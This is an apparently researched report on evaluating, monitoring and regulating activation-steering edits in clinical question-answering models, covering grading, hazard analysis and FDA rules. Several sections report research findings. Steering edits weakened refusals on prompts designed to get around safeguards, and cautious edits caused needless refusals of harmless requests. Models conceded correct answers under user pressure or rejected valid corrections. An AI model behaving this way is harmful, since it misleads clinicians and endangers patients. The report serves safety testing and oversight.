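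Models don't always score worse in free text. In the team's earlier experiment, on an asthma case that language models had written under a physician's direction, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 runs when it had to pick a letter and in all 25 when it wrote freely. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 0 and 25 runs, respectively. The two Claude models got all 25 right in both formats. After the larger study, the team dropped its general claim that natural conversation corrects triage errors.

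The replication did not test ChatGPT Health, so it can't rule out a problem with that product. The models also wrote a new reply for each format, so the design can't fully separate changes in the advice from changes in how the judges scored it. Still, the same models and cases can yield an emergency error rate of 17% or 50%, so any single figure is a poor basis for approving or rejecting an edit.

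The effect also differs among the small open models that developers can edit. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) used the same 60 cases. With the patient's own words, switching from letters to free text raised Gemma 3 4B's accuracy from 55.0% to 71.7% but lowered Gemma 3 12B's from 81.7% to 71.7%. Shuffling which letter stood for which recommendation raised the 4B model's accuracy on the letter format to 69.8%. An edit could produce a similar gain by offsetting an effect of the answer layout, without making the model better at triage.

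An edit therefore needs testing in the format the tool will use, and multiple-choice tests need shuffled options. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues also recommend reporting overly urgent advice separately from advice that is not urgent enough. They suggest scripting the patient's replies in advance so the model can ask questions before anyone scores its recommendation.

Testers should count replies in which the scoring program finds no answer separately from wrong answers. When Liu asked for very short answers, accuracy fell to 2.5%, mainly because the scoring program could not find an answer in 90% of the replies.

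### Blind grading by clinicians

Clinicians should grade free-text answers without knowing whether the edited or unedited model produced them. The developer should present the answers in random order and remove obvious clues. Some clues will remain, since an edit may make a model open every reply in the same way. Asking the graders to guess which model produced each answer shows whether the blinding worked.

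Graders should record what the answer recommends separately from what they would recommend. In the triage replication, a physician reviewed 15 disputed replies. In all 15, the physician agreed with at least one AI judge about what the model had advised, but the physician's own recommendation fell within the benchmark's accepted range in only 6. Most of the apparent grading errors were therefore disagreements about the right care, and developers need to settle these before judging whether an edit helped or hurt.

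At least two clinicians should grade each answer, especially when they have to explain an error. Two clinical students who checked Liu's labels agreed only moderately on whether an error was overthinking, a false fact or faulty logic (a kappa of 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

AI graders can check many more answers than clinicians can. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that the grader for the original HealthBench agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with one another. But a grader can agree with doctors on average and still miss a rare fatal dose, so clinicians should still read every answer that the edit changed in a high-risk category.

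### Patient groups and languages

An edit can help on average and still harm one group of patients. The most direct test changes only one detail of a case, such as the patient's race or sex. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health this way. Among clearly urgent cases, the tool under-triaged 19 of 112 when the patient was Black and 16 of 112 when the prompt didn't mention race. The difference was not significant, but the 95% interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.51 to 7.53, so the odds of under-triage could be anywhere from half as high to more than seven times as high for Black patients.

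Basu and colleagues had a similar difficulty with Steerling-8B, which detected 48.5% of hazards when the patient was described as Black and 37.1% when described as Hispanic. They found no significant difference in overall accuracy between groups, but with 132 hazards per group, the gap in detection could plausibly be anything from zero to more than 20 points.

Each group therefore needs enough cases of its own. If the 3,000 clean reviews in the earlier example were split evenly among ten groups, they would show only that the serious error rate in each group is below about 1 in 100.

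The developer should also test each language the tool will accept. A direction computed from English examples might have a weaker or different effect on a question in Spanish, and the gate might not open. The test questions should come from people who speak the language rather than from machine translations, which tend to keep the structure of the English original.

### What reporting standards ask for

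Medical researchers have agreed on checklists for reporting studies of AI, and the right one depends on the stage of testing:

- **TRIPOD-LLM** (2025) covers studies that develop or evaluate language models. It asks for the model version, the data, the prompts and settings, and an account of who judged the output and how.
- **DECIDE-AI** (2022) covers small early studies in live care. It asks how clinicians used the advice, how often they agreed with it, what errors occurred and whether anyone changed the system during the study.
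- **CONSORT-AI** (2020) covers randomised trials. It asks for the software version, how staff select and enter the data, how the output feeds into decisions, and an analysis of errors.

None of them has an item specifically for activation edits. A useful report would add the layers or heads edited, the direction and the examples used to find it, the strength of the edit, the gate's threshold and the results of each control.

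A study can be unsound even if its checklist is complete. Basu and colleagues filled in TRIPOD+AI, a related standard for prediction models, and marked "model development" as not applicable because the models were already trained. But the team had developed the direction themselves, and test cases leaked into the method at that step. Developers should treat the edit as a model they have built and report its development in full.

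### From benchmark to clinic

Each stage of testing brings in a part of clinical practice that the previous one left out.

| Stage | What it adds | Published medical edits |
|---|---|---|
| Public benchmark | A quick comparison with other methods | Several |
| Unseen local cases | Real records and messages | A few, in part |
| Silent trial | Live questions, with answers hidden from clinicians | None found |
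| Small supervised study | Clinicians who act on the answers | None found |
| Randomised trial | A fair comparison of decisions or patient outcomes | None found |

Two studies of edited models have come closest to clinical use. Basu and colleagues included 200 real patient messages, though not unseen ones. Tripathi and colleagues used unseen discharge summaries but scripted the users who challenged the model. Unedited language models have gone much further. ChatEHR is in daily use at Stanford, and researchers have run randomised trials of how physicians respond to AI advice.

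A promising edit would next go through a silent trial. The hospital would run the edited and unedited versions on the same incoming questions without showing clinicians either answer, so the trial would pose no risk to patients. Reviewers would then grade the answers that differed, along with a random sample of the rest to find errors that both versions made. The trial would also measure how often the gate opens on real questions and how much the edit slows the tool.

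A silent trial can test only the first reply in a conversation, because a clinician who never sees the answer can't object to it. An edit meant to stop a model from abandoning correct answers when a clinician objects would therefore need a supervised study. Clinicians could record their decisions before seeing the tool's answer, and a pharmacist or second physician could check any changed decision before it reached the patient.

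## How edits fail and how to record the failures

An edit that passes its trials will still fail on some questions after release. The faulty answers usually read as smoothly as the good ones, so staff can't rely on spotting them by reading them. Staff need to know how each kind of failure arises and how it shows up in the tool's logs and test scores.

### Right answers made wrong

Disruptions occurred even in the gated study by Tripathi and colleagues. When users pressed a model to contradict a patient's record, the edited model did so sooner than the unedited one in 12 of 600 sequences for MedGemma (2%) and 48 of 600 for Gemma (8%).

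Gemma's higher rate may partly reflect interference between its two pushes, though there was little sign of this in the model's internals. The pushes used mostly different attention heads (scoring 85.7 out of 100 for separation), but they scored only 50 for separation in the test of the model's behaviour. The team averaged four such measures into one score of 77.3, which hides the weak result, so a developer who combines two edits should report the behavioural test separately.

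To find internal differences between the harmed and helped sequences, the team then recorded which heads were active during related behaviours, such as speculating, overclaiming and conceding a point, and compared those patterns with the activations in each sequence. A simple classifier separated harmed from helped sequences with an AUROC of 0.72 for Gemma and 0.71 for MedGemma. Harm therefore tends to accompany a wider shift in behaviour, although the team notes that this is only an association.

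The classifier would work poorly as a warning system. If it were equally accurate on harmed and helped sequences, it would flag about 34 of Gemma's 48 harmed sequences and 140 of the 487 helped ones, so only one warning in five would be correct. For MedGemma, about one in twenty would be. The classifier also can't run until the user has made all four challenges, and by then the model may already have given in.

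A more reliable way to find disruptions is to rerun a sample of questions with the edit off and look for those the system answered correctly without the edit but incorrectly with it.

### Gates that open at the wrong time

The gate that decides when to apply an edit can miss a question that needs one, which leaves the original error in place, or apply an edit to an ordinary question, which risks making a good answer worse. Both errors happen because the gate is a classifier trained on examples that may not resemble the clinic's questions.

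Herbster and colleagues found that the edit misfired in Llama-3.3-70B because many tokens from ordinary test questions fell near the boundary between honest and dishonest activations, or on the wrong side of it. The version of the edit that moves such tokens to a fixed target therefore reduced the model's general ability, while the version that mirrors them across the boundary did less damage. The fixed-target version caused no such loss in Qwen3.6-27B.

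An operator can monitor how often the gate opens. A sudden change may mean that the gate has stopped working properly, or only that users are asking different questions. Running the gate on a fixed set of messages with known labels distinguishes the two, because its results on that set should stay the same if the gate still works.

### Valid corrections refused

An edit that helps a model resist false claims can also make it resist true ones. When Tripathi and colleagues planted a wrong answer and asked the models to recheck, MedGemma rejected information from the record in 2 of 100 cases, and Gemma in none. With so few cases, MedGemma's true rate could be from 0.2% to 7%, and Gemma's could be as high as 3.6%.

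The gates averaged about 0.5 out of 1 during these legitimate requests, except for MedGemma's false-claim gate, which was almost fully open. The team suggests that stronger or more persistent steering can occasionally make a model less willing to correct itself.

Real corrections may be harder to handle than the ones in this test, where the user asked for a recheck without stating the right answer. A clinician would probably write, "No, she's allergic to penicillin," which has the same form as a false challenge. The gate reads only the latest message, so it can't check the claim against the record. The record may also be out of date. If the patient reacted to a drug an hour ago, the edited model may keep answering that the record lists no such allergy, which is dangerous even though it matches the record.

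Reviewers should look for conversations in which a clinician makes the same correction twice, as a sign of failure. They should read those conversations in full, because the clinician will sometimes be wrong and the model right to resist the correction.

### Changes in behaviour nobody targeted

An edit can fix its target, pass the usual checks and still damage a related ability. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) tested five editing methods for making a model follow a supplied passage when it conflicts with the model's memory, using four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. On Llama-3.1-8B, the edits raised the share of questions on which the model followed the passage from 35% to between 52% and 57%. Accuracy without any passage stayed about the same, and general exam scores mostly held up.

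The edit reduced accuracy when the team supplied a passage on a related topic that didn't answer the question. Llama's accuracy fell from 46% without the edit to between 21% and 25% with it, and the loss across all four models was 10 to 25 percentage points. This matters for retrieval systems because most of the passages they find may be irrelevant, as they were in Kim and colleagues' study. A test set for such an edit should therefore include questions paired with irrelevant passages, such as a question about one statin with the label for another.

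#### Weaker refusals of harmful requests

Edits can also weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests, which matters most for tools open to the public. Goyal and Daumé found this with edits meant to stop needless refusals. The edited models still refused most plainly worded harmful requests, but their safety scores fell by 5 to 30 points on prompts designed to get around safeguards.

An edit's effect on safety depends on its direction. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) tested edits for traits such as openness and sycophancy on six models. Some edits raised the rate of unsafe answers by up to 57 points, while others lowered it by up to 50. In five of the models, most of the variation depended on how closely the edit's direction lined up with the direction the model uses to refuse. A developer can measure this overlap before release, but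 it did not predict the effect in the smallest model.

Removing the overlap helps only a little, according to Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* They instead trained a direction r to remove from the edit. For an edit v and an r of length 1, the repaired edit is:

v* = v − (r·v)r

The training searches for an r whose removal restores refusals of harmful requests, while limiting changes to the edit's intended effect and new refusals of harmless requests. The table shows the average share of harmful requests that received unsafe answers across three edits and seven types of test.

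| Model | No edit | Edit | Edit without the known refusal direction | Repaired edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

The repaired edits kept an average of 88% of the intended effect on Qwen2.5-14B and slightly more than 100% on the other two models, so much of the safety damage seems avoidable. But these edits changed traits such as power-seeking, so a developer would have to test the repair on a medical truthfulness edit.

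#### Limiting side effects in general

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, propose a measure of side effects that doesn't require a list of the behaviours to protect. For an activation h before the edit and x after it, with both scaled to length 1, the damage is:

damage = (x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h)

The matrix Σ comes from the model's activations on ordinary text and gives more weight to directions the model uses heavily. Suppose each activation has two numbers, with weights of 4 and 1. Moving the first number by 0.1 adds a penalty of 0.04, while moving the second by the same amount adds 0.01. A standard edit penalizes both moves equally.

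On Qwen2.5-14B, accuracy on six general benchmarks fell as this measure rose (correlations stronger than −0.9). The proposed method finds the change that reaches a chosen alignment with the target direction with the smallest penalty. For the same steering success, it achieved up to 20% higher accuracy than simply adding that direction, and it required 0.9–4% more computation.

### Over-caution, vagueness and empty answers

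Pushing a model toward caution can make it decline questions it should answer. Li and Kasneci measured this effect on Llama-3.1-8B by removing limits from their repair method. Without the limit on false refusals, the model's refusal rate on harmless requests was 13 percentage points higher than before the edit. Removing the limit on changes to the intended effect as well raised the increase to 50 points. With both limits in place, false refusals did not increase.

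Harmless requests that sound dangerous are the most sensitive test for needless refusals. Even the properly repaired edits raised refusals of these requests by up to 3.2 points, while refusals of everyday requests hardly changed. A clinical version of the test could ask for the lethal dose of paracetamol, which a poisons specialist has good reason to know. Operators should track how often the tool declines, and have reviewers mark answers that give only general advice when the clinician asked for a specific dose.

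An edit that is too strong can also break the text. In *Steering Under Compression*, Bhandari and Wade (2026) steered four models toward shorter or longer reasoning. They could shorten it by only 12–30%, depending on the model, before stronger edits produced empty answers. When they steered toward longer reasoning, answers grew steadily and then ran on until they hit the length limit.

Average answer length hid this problem because it was calculated only from answers that ended properly. Bhandari and Wade therefore recommend monitoring the failure rate, which would include empty, endless and repetitive answers. In long conversations, operators can also count sentences that nearly repeat an earlier one, as Herbster and colleagues did. This count has to be compared with one from the unedited model, since repetition increases as any conversation gets longer.

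### After an update, compression or a new prompt

Developers compute an edit from one version of a model, so an update could make the edit useless, though it doesn't always. Herbster and colleagues took an honesty direction from the original Llama-3.3-70B and applied it to a version later fine-tuned on risky financial advice. The fine-tuning had lowered the model's honesty score from 56.3% to 46.2%, and the old direction raised it to 79.4%. However, this test measured whether the model's statements matched its internal knowledge, not whether it got medical facts right.

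Later fine-tuning can weaken or remove an edit. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, built edits into the weights of five models and then fine-tuned the models on general instructions. An edit for shorter answers kept 73% of its effect on average, with all of the effect remaining in three Llama models, 29% in Qwen3-14B and none in SOLAR-10.7B. An edit that reduced refusals kept only 31% on average, even though only about 0.1% of the training examples contained refusals.

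In every case, fine-tuning reversed less than 1% of the edit's change to the weights, so checking that an edit is still in the model file can't show that it still works. Glass and colleagues recommend testing the behaviour again after any further training.

Hospitals often compress models to fit their hardware, storing each weight in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16. Makarov (2026), in *One Vector or Many?*, applied edits against toxic language to 4-bit versions of two small models. Edits computed on the uncompressed models worked about as well as edits recomputed after compression. Bhandari and Wade recomputed directions on compressed models and found them nearly parallel to the originals, with cosine similarities of at least 0.945, where 1 means the same direction.

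Compression can damage the model itself. Compressing Mistral-7B to 4 bits lowered its score on school mathematics from 54.5% to 36.5%, before any edit was applied. An operator who tested only whether the edit still worked would miss this loss.

A new prompt or answer format changes the activations the edit acts on, so the edit also needs retesting and may need a different strength, as with *TruthX*. Scores with the edit on and off will move closer together if the edit has lost its effect, and both will fall if the model itself has got worse.

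### Risk management and a complete hazard entry

ISO 14971 is the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, including software. It defines risk as the combination of a harm's likelihood and severity. The manufacturer decides in advance which risks it will accept, then lists what could go wrong, estimates each risk, reduces it and checks that the reduction worked. The manufacturer must also judge the product's overall remaining risk and update the risk management file with what it learns after release.

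The standard ranks designing out the danger as the best way to reduce a risk, followed by protective measures such as alarms, and then warnings and training. A notice telling clinicians to double-check answers is a warning, so it is the weakest kind of control.

The following entry covers an edited tool that answers questions from patient records. All the figures are illustrative.

| Field | Entry |
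|---|---|
| Hazard | The tool denies a penicillin allergy that the patient's record lists |
| Cause | A clinician writes, "I think she's allergic to penicillin. Can she have amoxicillin?" The gate mistakes the true statement for a false claim, and the edit pushes the model to deny it. Without the edit, the model answers correctly |
| Path to harm | The clinician orders amoxicillin, which is a penicillin, and neither the ordering system nor the pharmacist stops it |
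| Harm | Severe allergic reaction |
| Severity | 5 out of 5 (possible death) |
| Likelihood before controls | Up to one severe reaction every 4 years |
| Detection | Allergy alert in the ordering system, pharmacist's check, and a nightly comparison of the tool's answers with allergy lists |
| Main control | Software recognises allergy questions and displays the record's allergy list instead of a model-written answer |
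| Supporting control | Training tells clinicians to confirm allergies in the chart |
| Test of the main control | The software recognised 980 of 1,000 allergy questions |
| Remaining risk | Up to one severe reaction every 200 years, within the manufacturer's limit of one every 100 years |
| New risk from the control | The list may omit an allergy that appears only in the notes; this needs its own entry |
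| Owner and review | Clinical safety officer; review every six months and after any change to the model, edit, gate or prompt |

The likelihood of a severe reaction is estimated from several assumptions. Suppose clinicians ask 50,000 allergy questions a year, and the edit disrupted none of 3,000 test answers. The true disruption rate could still be about 1 in 1,000, or 50 wrong answers a year. If clinicians act on half of these, and the alert and the pharmacist stop 90% of the resulting 25 orders, 2.5 patients a year take the drug. If one in ten of them reacts severely, that is 0.25 severe reactions a year. The main control leaves 2% of the questions to the model, which reduces the estimate to 0.005 a year.

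Each assumption in the estimate can be wrong. If busy staff override most alerts and the two checks stop only half of the orders, the remaining risk is five times as high, at one reaction every 40 years, and exceeds the limit. The manufacturer should replace the assumptions with measured rates as soon as it has them. Detection counts in the estimate only if someone acts before the patient takes the drug, so the nightly comparison helps find a recurring fault but may come too late for the first patient.

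### What to record so others can reproduce the edit

When an edit causes a wrong answer, investigators need to rerun the same system, so the record should be detailed enough for someone outside the original team to do this.

| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Model version | Exact release, a checksum of the weight file, and any compression |
| Sites | Layers and heads edited, and the tokens the edit changes |
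| Direction file | The file, its checksum, how it was scaled, and the random seed |
| Strength | The value for each direction, and any fading during the answer |
| Gate | The classifier file, its threshold, and the text it reads |
| Prompt and decoding settings | Full system prompt, layout of retrieved passages, randomness settings and length limit |
| Calibration data | Every example used to compute the direction or choose a setting, with its label and source |
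| Test results | Each answer with the edit on and off, the grade, and the version of the scoring program |
| Software and hardware | Versions of the main code libraries, and the graphics card |

A record of an edit can be useless if it omits a small detail. In Bhandari and Wade's tests, Mistral worked normally only at edit strengths between −4 and 4, while Gemma did so between −200 and 200. A recorded strength of 5 therefore means little unless the record also gives the model and the scaling of the direction. Makarov found that changing only the random seed altered one type of edit as much as 4-bit compression did.

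Which tokens are edited also matters. Bhandari and Wade first tested for damage with multiple-choice questions, and accuracy stayed the same at every edit strength. Their edit changed only the last token, so it acted just once before the model chose an answer. When they edited every token, accuracy fell from 80% to 36%.

They also kept a dated log of every departure from their original plan, a good practice for a hospital to copy. One entry describes an error in the program that read the models' answers. Fixing it changed the grades of 1,644 answers and showed that a run that had seemed to fail was sound. Without the log and the saved answers, nobody could have told a change in the model from a change in the scoring.

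### Monitoring after release

A fixed regression set is a collection of questions that the team runs on a schedule and after every change, with the edit on and off. It should include ordinary questions, dangerous drug combinations, irrelevant passages, false challenges, valid corrections and harmless requests that sound alarming. The team should report each group separately, because a combined score can hide a fall in one group behind a rise in another. Clinicians need to update the expected answers when guidelines change, and developers should not use the set to tune the edit.

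Alarm limits for the gate-firing rate should allow for ordinary variation. If a gate normally opens on 4% of questions and the tool receives 1,000 questions a day, the gate will open about 40 times a day, with a standard deviation of about 6. An alarm set at three standard deviations would sound below 21 or above 59. Questions vary by clinic and day of the week, so the hospital should adjust these limits using its own data.

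**Sampled review** finds more errors when reviewers concentrate on answers the edit changed. Suppose the edit disrupts 1 answer in 1,000. A review of 200 random answers would have only an 18% chance of including a disrupted one. If the edit changes the clinical content of 5% of answers, 1 in 50 of the changed answers is disrupted, and a review of 200 of them has a 98% chance of including one. To find 200 such answers, the hospital would have to run about 4,000 questions with and without the edit and use software that ignores changes of wording to pick out changes in clinical content. Reviewers should also read some unchanged answers, as in a silent trial.

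**An off switch** lets staff stop the edit without waiting for a new software release. The team should decide beforehand who may use it, what will replace the edited answers, and which findings require it, such as one confirmed disruption that could have killed a patient. Returning to the unedited model brings back the errors the edit was meant to prevent, so for some questions it may be safer to withhold answers until the team finds the cause.

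The switch that turns off the edits needs testing. With the edits and randomness both off, the system should give the same answers as the unedited model. Staff should also start new conversations after using the switch, because earlier edited replies remain in the prompt and can influence later ones. If the tool uses a probe to decide which answers to withhold, the switch should restore the probe built for the unedited model.

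After any serious failure, the team should save the full conversation, the gate's outputs and the configuration before changing anything. It should also check whether the law requires a report. The team can then replay the question with the edit on and off. If only the edited model makes the error, the team should record the case as a disruption in the hazard file and add the question to the regression set.

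## What regulators require when an edit changes the software

A maker that adds an edit to a clinical tool, adjusts the edit's strength or switches it off may be changing a medical device. If so, the law determines what the maker must show and whether a regulator must agree before clinicians use the new version. The main US, EU and UK rules do not mention activation edits, so applying the rules to them takes some interpretation.

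### Whether the tool is a medical device

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a device if its maker intends it to help diagnose, treat or prevent disease. In 2016, Congress excluded some decision-support software for clinicians. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance dated 29 January that replaced a version from earlier that month, explains the four conditions for this exclusion. The software must meet all of them:

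1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as a heart trace.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's details, clinical studies or guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional, or gives one recommendations, on preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It lets that professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely mainly on the software to make a decision about a patient.

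The conditions are in the statute and bind everyone. FDA's explanations of them are recommendations, and a maker may argue for a different reading.

A tool that answers pharmacists' questions about drug interactions can meet the first three conditions, but one that writes X-ray reports fails the first, with or without an edit. Whether a chart assistant meets the first condition depends on its inputs. FDA counts repeated readings from a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern, but generally not blood pressure taken at separate visits.

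FDA changed its reading of the third condition in 2026. According to FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026), the 2022 guidance treated software as a device if it gave one specific answer instead of a list of options. The new version drops that language. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, FDA intends not to enforce the device rules, a policy called enforcement discretion. Whether a patient on simvastatin can take clarithromycin is a question with only one clinically appropriate answer. Enforcement discretion gives a maker less security than the exclusion does, because FDA can withdraw it without a change in the law. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the revision keeps many existing policies and is not a fundamental deregulatory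 shift.

The fourth condition is the hardest to meet for a tool that answers from the model's memory. A pharmacist can open a cited drug label and check the warning, but can't review a direction that the software adds to an attention head. An edit therefore probably doesn't help a tool qualify for the exclusion. Retrieval can help if the cited passage supports the claim.

The exclusion covers only software for health professionals, whom FDA defines broadly enough to include nurses and pharmacists. A tool that gives the same drug advice to patients doesn't qualify, although FDA leaves some low-risk patient software alone under other policies. The difference makes sense because patients are less able to tell when an answer is wrong. If one product serves both groups, some of its functions may be devices while others are not.

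Few authorised devices resemble clinical question-answering systems. FDA has authorised about 1,450 devices that use AI, most of them in radiology, cardiology and neurology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares device submissions, reports that FDA cleared a language-model product from the company UpDoc in December 2025. MedTech Dive reported after August 2026 that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. Both reports could be right if UpDoc's product was not yet on sale, or if its clearance mainly covered something other than generated advice. Innolitics describes the product as a conversation wrapped around a fixed protocol.

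### Unchanged weights, changed software

Suppose a question-answering tool for pharmacists does not qualify for the exclusion, and FDA has cleared it. The maker finds that the tool misses some drug interactions and adds an edit to reduce those errors. The edit does not change the model file.

An inference-time edit still changes the software. FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) defines software as the electronic instructions that control a device's actions or output, and code that overwrites activations fits that definition. FDA treats all software modifications as design changes, including those that makers call a "patch", "code change" or "tweak". The maker therefore has to review, test, approve and document the edit under its quality system, whether or not FDA needs to see it first.

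A rule based on whether the weights change would also treat edits with the same effect differently. An edit shifts activations by the same amount whether it is built into the model's bias terms or runs as separate code, but only the built-in version changes the model file.

#### Whether FDA has to clear the edit first

Most AI devices reach the US market through a 510(k), a submission in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Under the federal regulation 21 CFR 807.81(a)(3), a maker needs a new 510(k) for a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", or for a major change in its intended use. In either case, the maker can't sell the changed device until FDA clears it.

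Under FDA's first principle for applying this test, a new 510(k) is likely required if the maker intends the change to significantly affect safety or effectiveness. One of FDA's examples is a change meant to mitigate a known risk. The effect can be positive or negative, so a maker can't avoid a submission by showing that the change is an improvement.

On a plain reading, an edit that aims to stop a tool from missing dangerous interactions is a change of this kind. FDA has not published a decision about an activation edit, so this is an interpretation. A maker who argued that the edit's effect is too small to be significant would also be giving up the main reason for adding it.

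A maker with a more modest purpose still has to assess the risks. FDA asks makers to look for unintended consequences and to consider effectiveness as well as safety. MPO's *Regulatory Perspectives*, an article on the 2016 draft, quotes two questions from FDA's flowchart. The first is whether the change creates or requires a new risk control for a situation that could cause significant harm. The second is whether it could significantly affect clinical functions or performance tied to the device's intended use. A truthfulness edit is a new risk control, so the maker would probably answer yes to the first question, and to the second if the edit changes many clinical answers.

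The table applies the guidance to several changes. The answers are readings of the text, not FDA rulings.

| Change to the cleared tool | New 510(k)? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Add an edit to reduce missed interactions | Likely | The maker intends it to mitigate a known risk |
| Raise the strength of a cleared edit | Likely, unless a plan that FDA authorised covers it | A stronger edit can disrupt right answers |
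| Add an edit that shortens answers | Depends on testing | A shorter answer may leave out a warning |
| Move a cleared edit from separate code into the bias terms | Probably not | The answers should stay the same, which the maker has to verify |
| Remove an edit to return to the cleared version | Probably not | The tool returns to its original specifications |

If a software update makes the tool less accurate, undoing the update returns the device to the specifications FDA cleared, but adding an edit to offset the loss creates a different device, even if overall accuracy returns to its earlier level.

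Switching the edit off in an emergency could put a version of the tool that FDA never reviewed into use. This can happen if the first version FDA cleared included the edit. A maker can avoid the problem by testing the tool with and without the edit and describing the off switch in the original submission.

### Getting later changes authorised in advance

A maker that expects to adjust its edit can ask FDA to authorise the adjustments in advance. It does this with a predetermined change control plan, which Congress wrote into device law as section 515C. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the final guidance of August 2025, recommends three parts:

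- The **description of modifications** lists each planned change and the performance the changed device must reach.
- The **modification protocol** gives the methods for developing, testing and releasing each change, with the criteria it must pass.
- The **impact assessment** weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and together with the others, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

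FDA staff explained such plans in a January 2025 webinar, FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), which covered an earlier edition of the guidance with the same three parts. A plan is optional and should contain only changes that would otherwise need a new submission. Before releasing a change under the plan, the maker checks that the plan lists it and that it followed the plan's methods and met its criteria. If so, the maker can release the change and document it. Otherwise, the ordinary rules apply.

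FDA authorises a plan only as part of a device's marketing submission. The maker in the pharmacy example therefore can't write a plan now and use it to add its first edit. It would have to submit the edited tool and the plan together, and could then use the plan for later adjustments.

*Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports on a research letter that found most makers of AI devices do not use predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) and called this a missed opportunity.

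#### A plan for adjusting an edit's strength

Suppose FDA clears the pharmacy tool with an edit at strength 4. The maker has also tested strengths 2, 3, 5 and 6, and wants permission to move between them. These numbers are illustrative.

| Part of the plan | Content |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Strength may change from 4 to 2, 3, 5 or 6. The direction, heads, gate, base model, prompt, retrieval system and sampling settings stay the same |
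| Protocol: reason to start | A monthly review finds too many missed interactions or too many needless refusals |
| Protocol: test | The tool answers 4,000 new questions from pharmacists at the old and new strengths, and clinicians grade the answers blind. It also answers 3,000 questions about dangerous combinations |
| Protocol: criteria | Accuracy falls by less than 1 percentage point, judged by the lower end of the 95% interval. The new strength causes no potentially fatal errors. Needless refusals stay below a set limit, and so do errors in each patient group |
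| Protocol: release | The new strength runs silently for two weeks, then at one hospital, then everywhere. The old setting remains available |
| Impact assessment | A stronger edit may disrupt right answers or make the tool refuse more. A weaker one may bring back missed interactions. Either may mislead the probe that decides which answers to withhold. Each risk has a matching test in the protocol |
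| If the change fails | The tool stays at strength 4, and the maker records the result |

The plan lists separate strengths instead of allowing anything between 2 and 6 because good results at 2 and 6 do not guarantee good results at 5. In a simple linear model, like the earlier two-number example, an answer that is right at both ends is also right in between, but real models are not linear.

The maker should also check that the test can pass a harmless change. Suppose the new strength changes whether 10% of answers are right, in equal numbers each way, so that true accuracy stays the same. With n questions, the 95% margin of error for the change in accuracy is:

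margin = 1.96 × √(0.10 / n)

For 4,000 questions this is about 1 percentage point, so the new strength would pass the accuracy criterion only about half the time, although it does no harm on average. It would need about 7,800 questions to have an 80% chance of passing.

Repeated attempts make a false pass more likely. A strength that truly lowers accuracy by 1 point has about a 2.5% chance of passing each test. If the maker tried four such strengths and the results were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be nearly 10%. The plan should therefore limit the number of attempts and require new questions each time.

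#### New directions and new base models

A new direction is harder to plan for than a new strength, because changing the strength alters how far activations move along a direction the maker has already tested. A new direction can affect different questions, weaken refusals or change how the tool uses retrieved passages, and the maker can't list those effects before computing the direction.

Some new directions might still fit in a plan. A maker could describe a fixed procedure, such as recomputing the direction every six months from the same kinds of examples and fully testing it each time, much like retraining a model on new data by a set method. A direction with a new aim, such as making the tool more cautious with children, would need its own entry in the plan or a new submission.

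Replacing the base model would probably fall outside the plan in the table. FDA authorised the plan for a specific version of the device. For a significant change that the plan does not cover, the maker must file a new submission and establish the plan again. The evidence behind the plan also comes from the old model, so it is of little use for judging the new one.

Makers of edited tools usually run an open-weight model themselves, so they can freeze the version. This gives them one advantage over makers that call a closed model, which the supplier may update.

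### FDA's 2026 discussion paper

On 18 August 2026, FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* under docket FDA-2026-N-7874 and asked for comments by 19 October. The agency states the paper is not draft or final guidance and sets no expectations for future submissions, so makers can't cite it as a rule. However, its 26 questions show which requirements FDA is considering.

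#### Two axes of risk

The paper sorts each device function by how independently it acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) describes four levels of independence. The right-hand column below adds examples from the pharmacy tool.

| Position | What the function does | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
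| Informational, non-directive | Gives information without urging an action | Summarises how clarithromycin affects simvastatin levels |
| Informational, action-directing | Pushes the user toward an action | Tells the pharmacist not to dispense clarithromycin |
| Action-taking, supervised | Acts under a clinician's supervision | Changes the order once a pharmacist approves |
| Action-taking, autonomous | Acts alone | Cancels the order |

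Both axes affect where software falls on the grid. In FDA's examples, autonomously prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat carries less risk than autonomously starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. Innolitics reports that FDA places advice on adjusting insulin high on the grid, even though it is only information, and places a suggestion to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy low.

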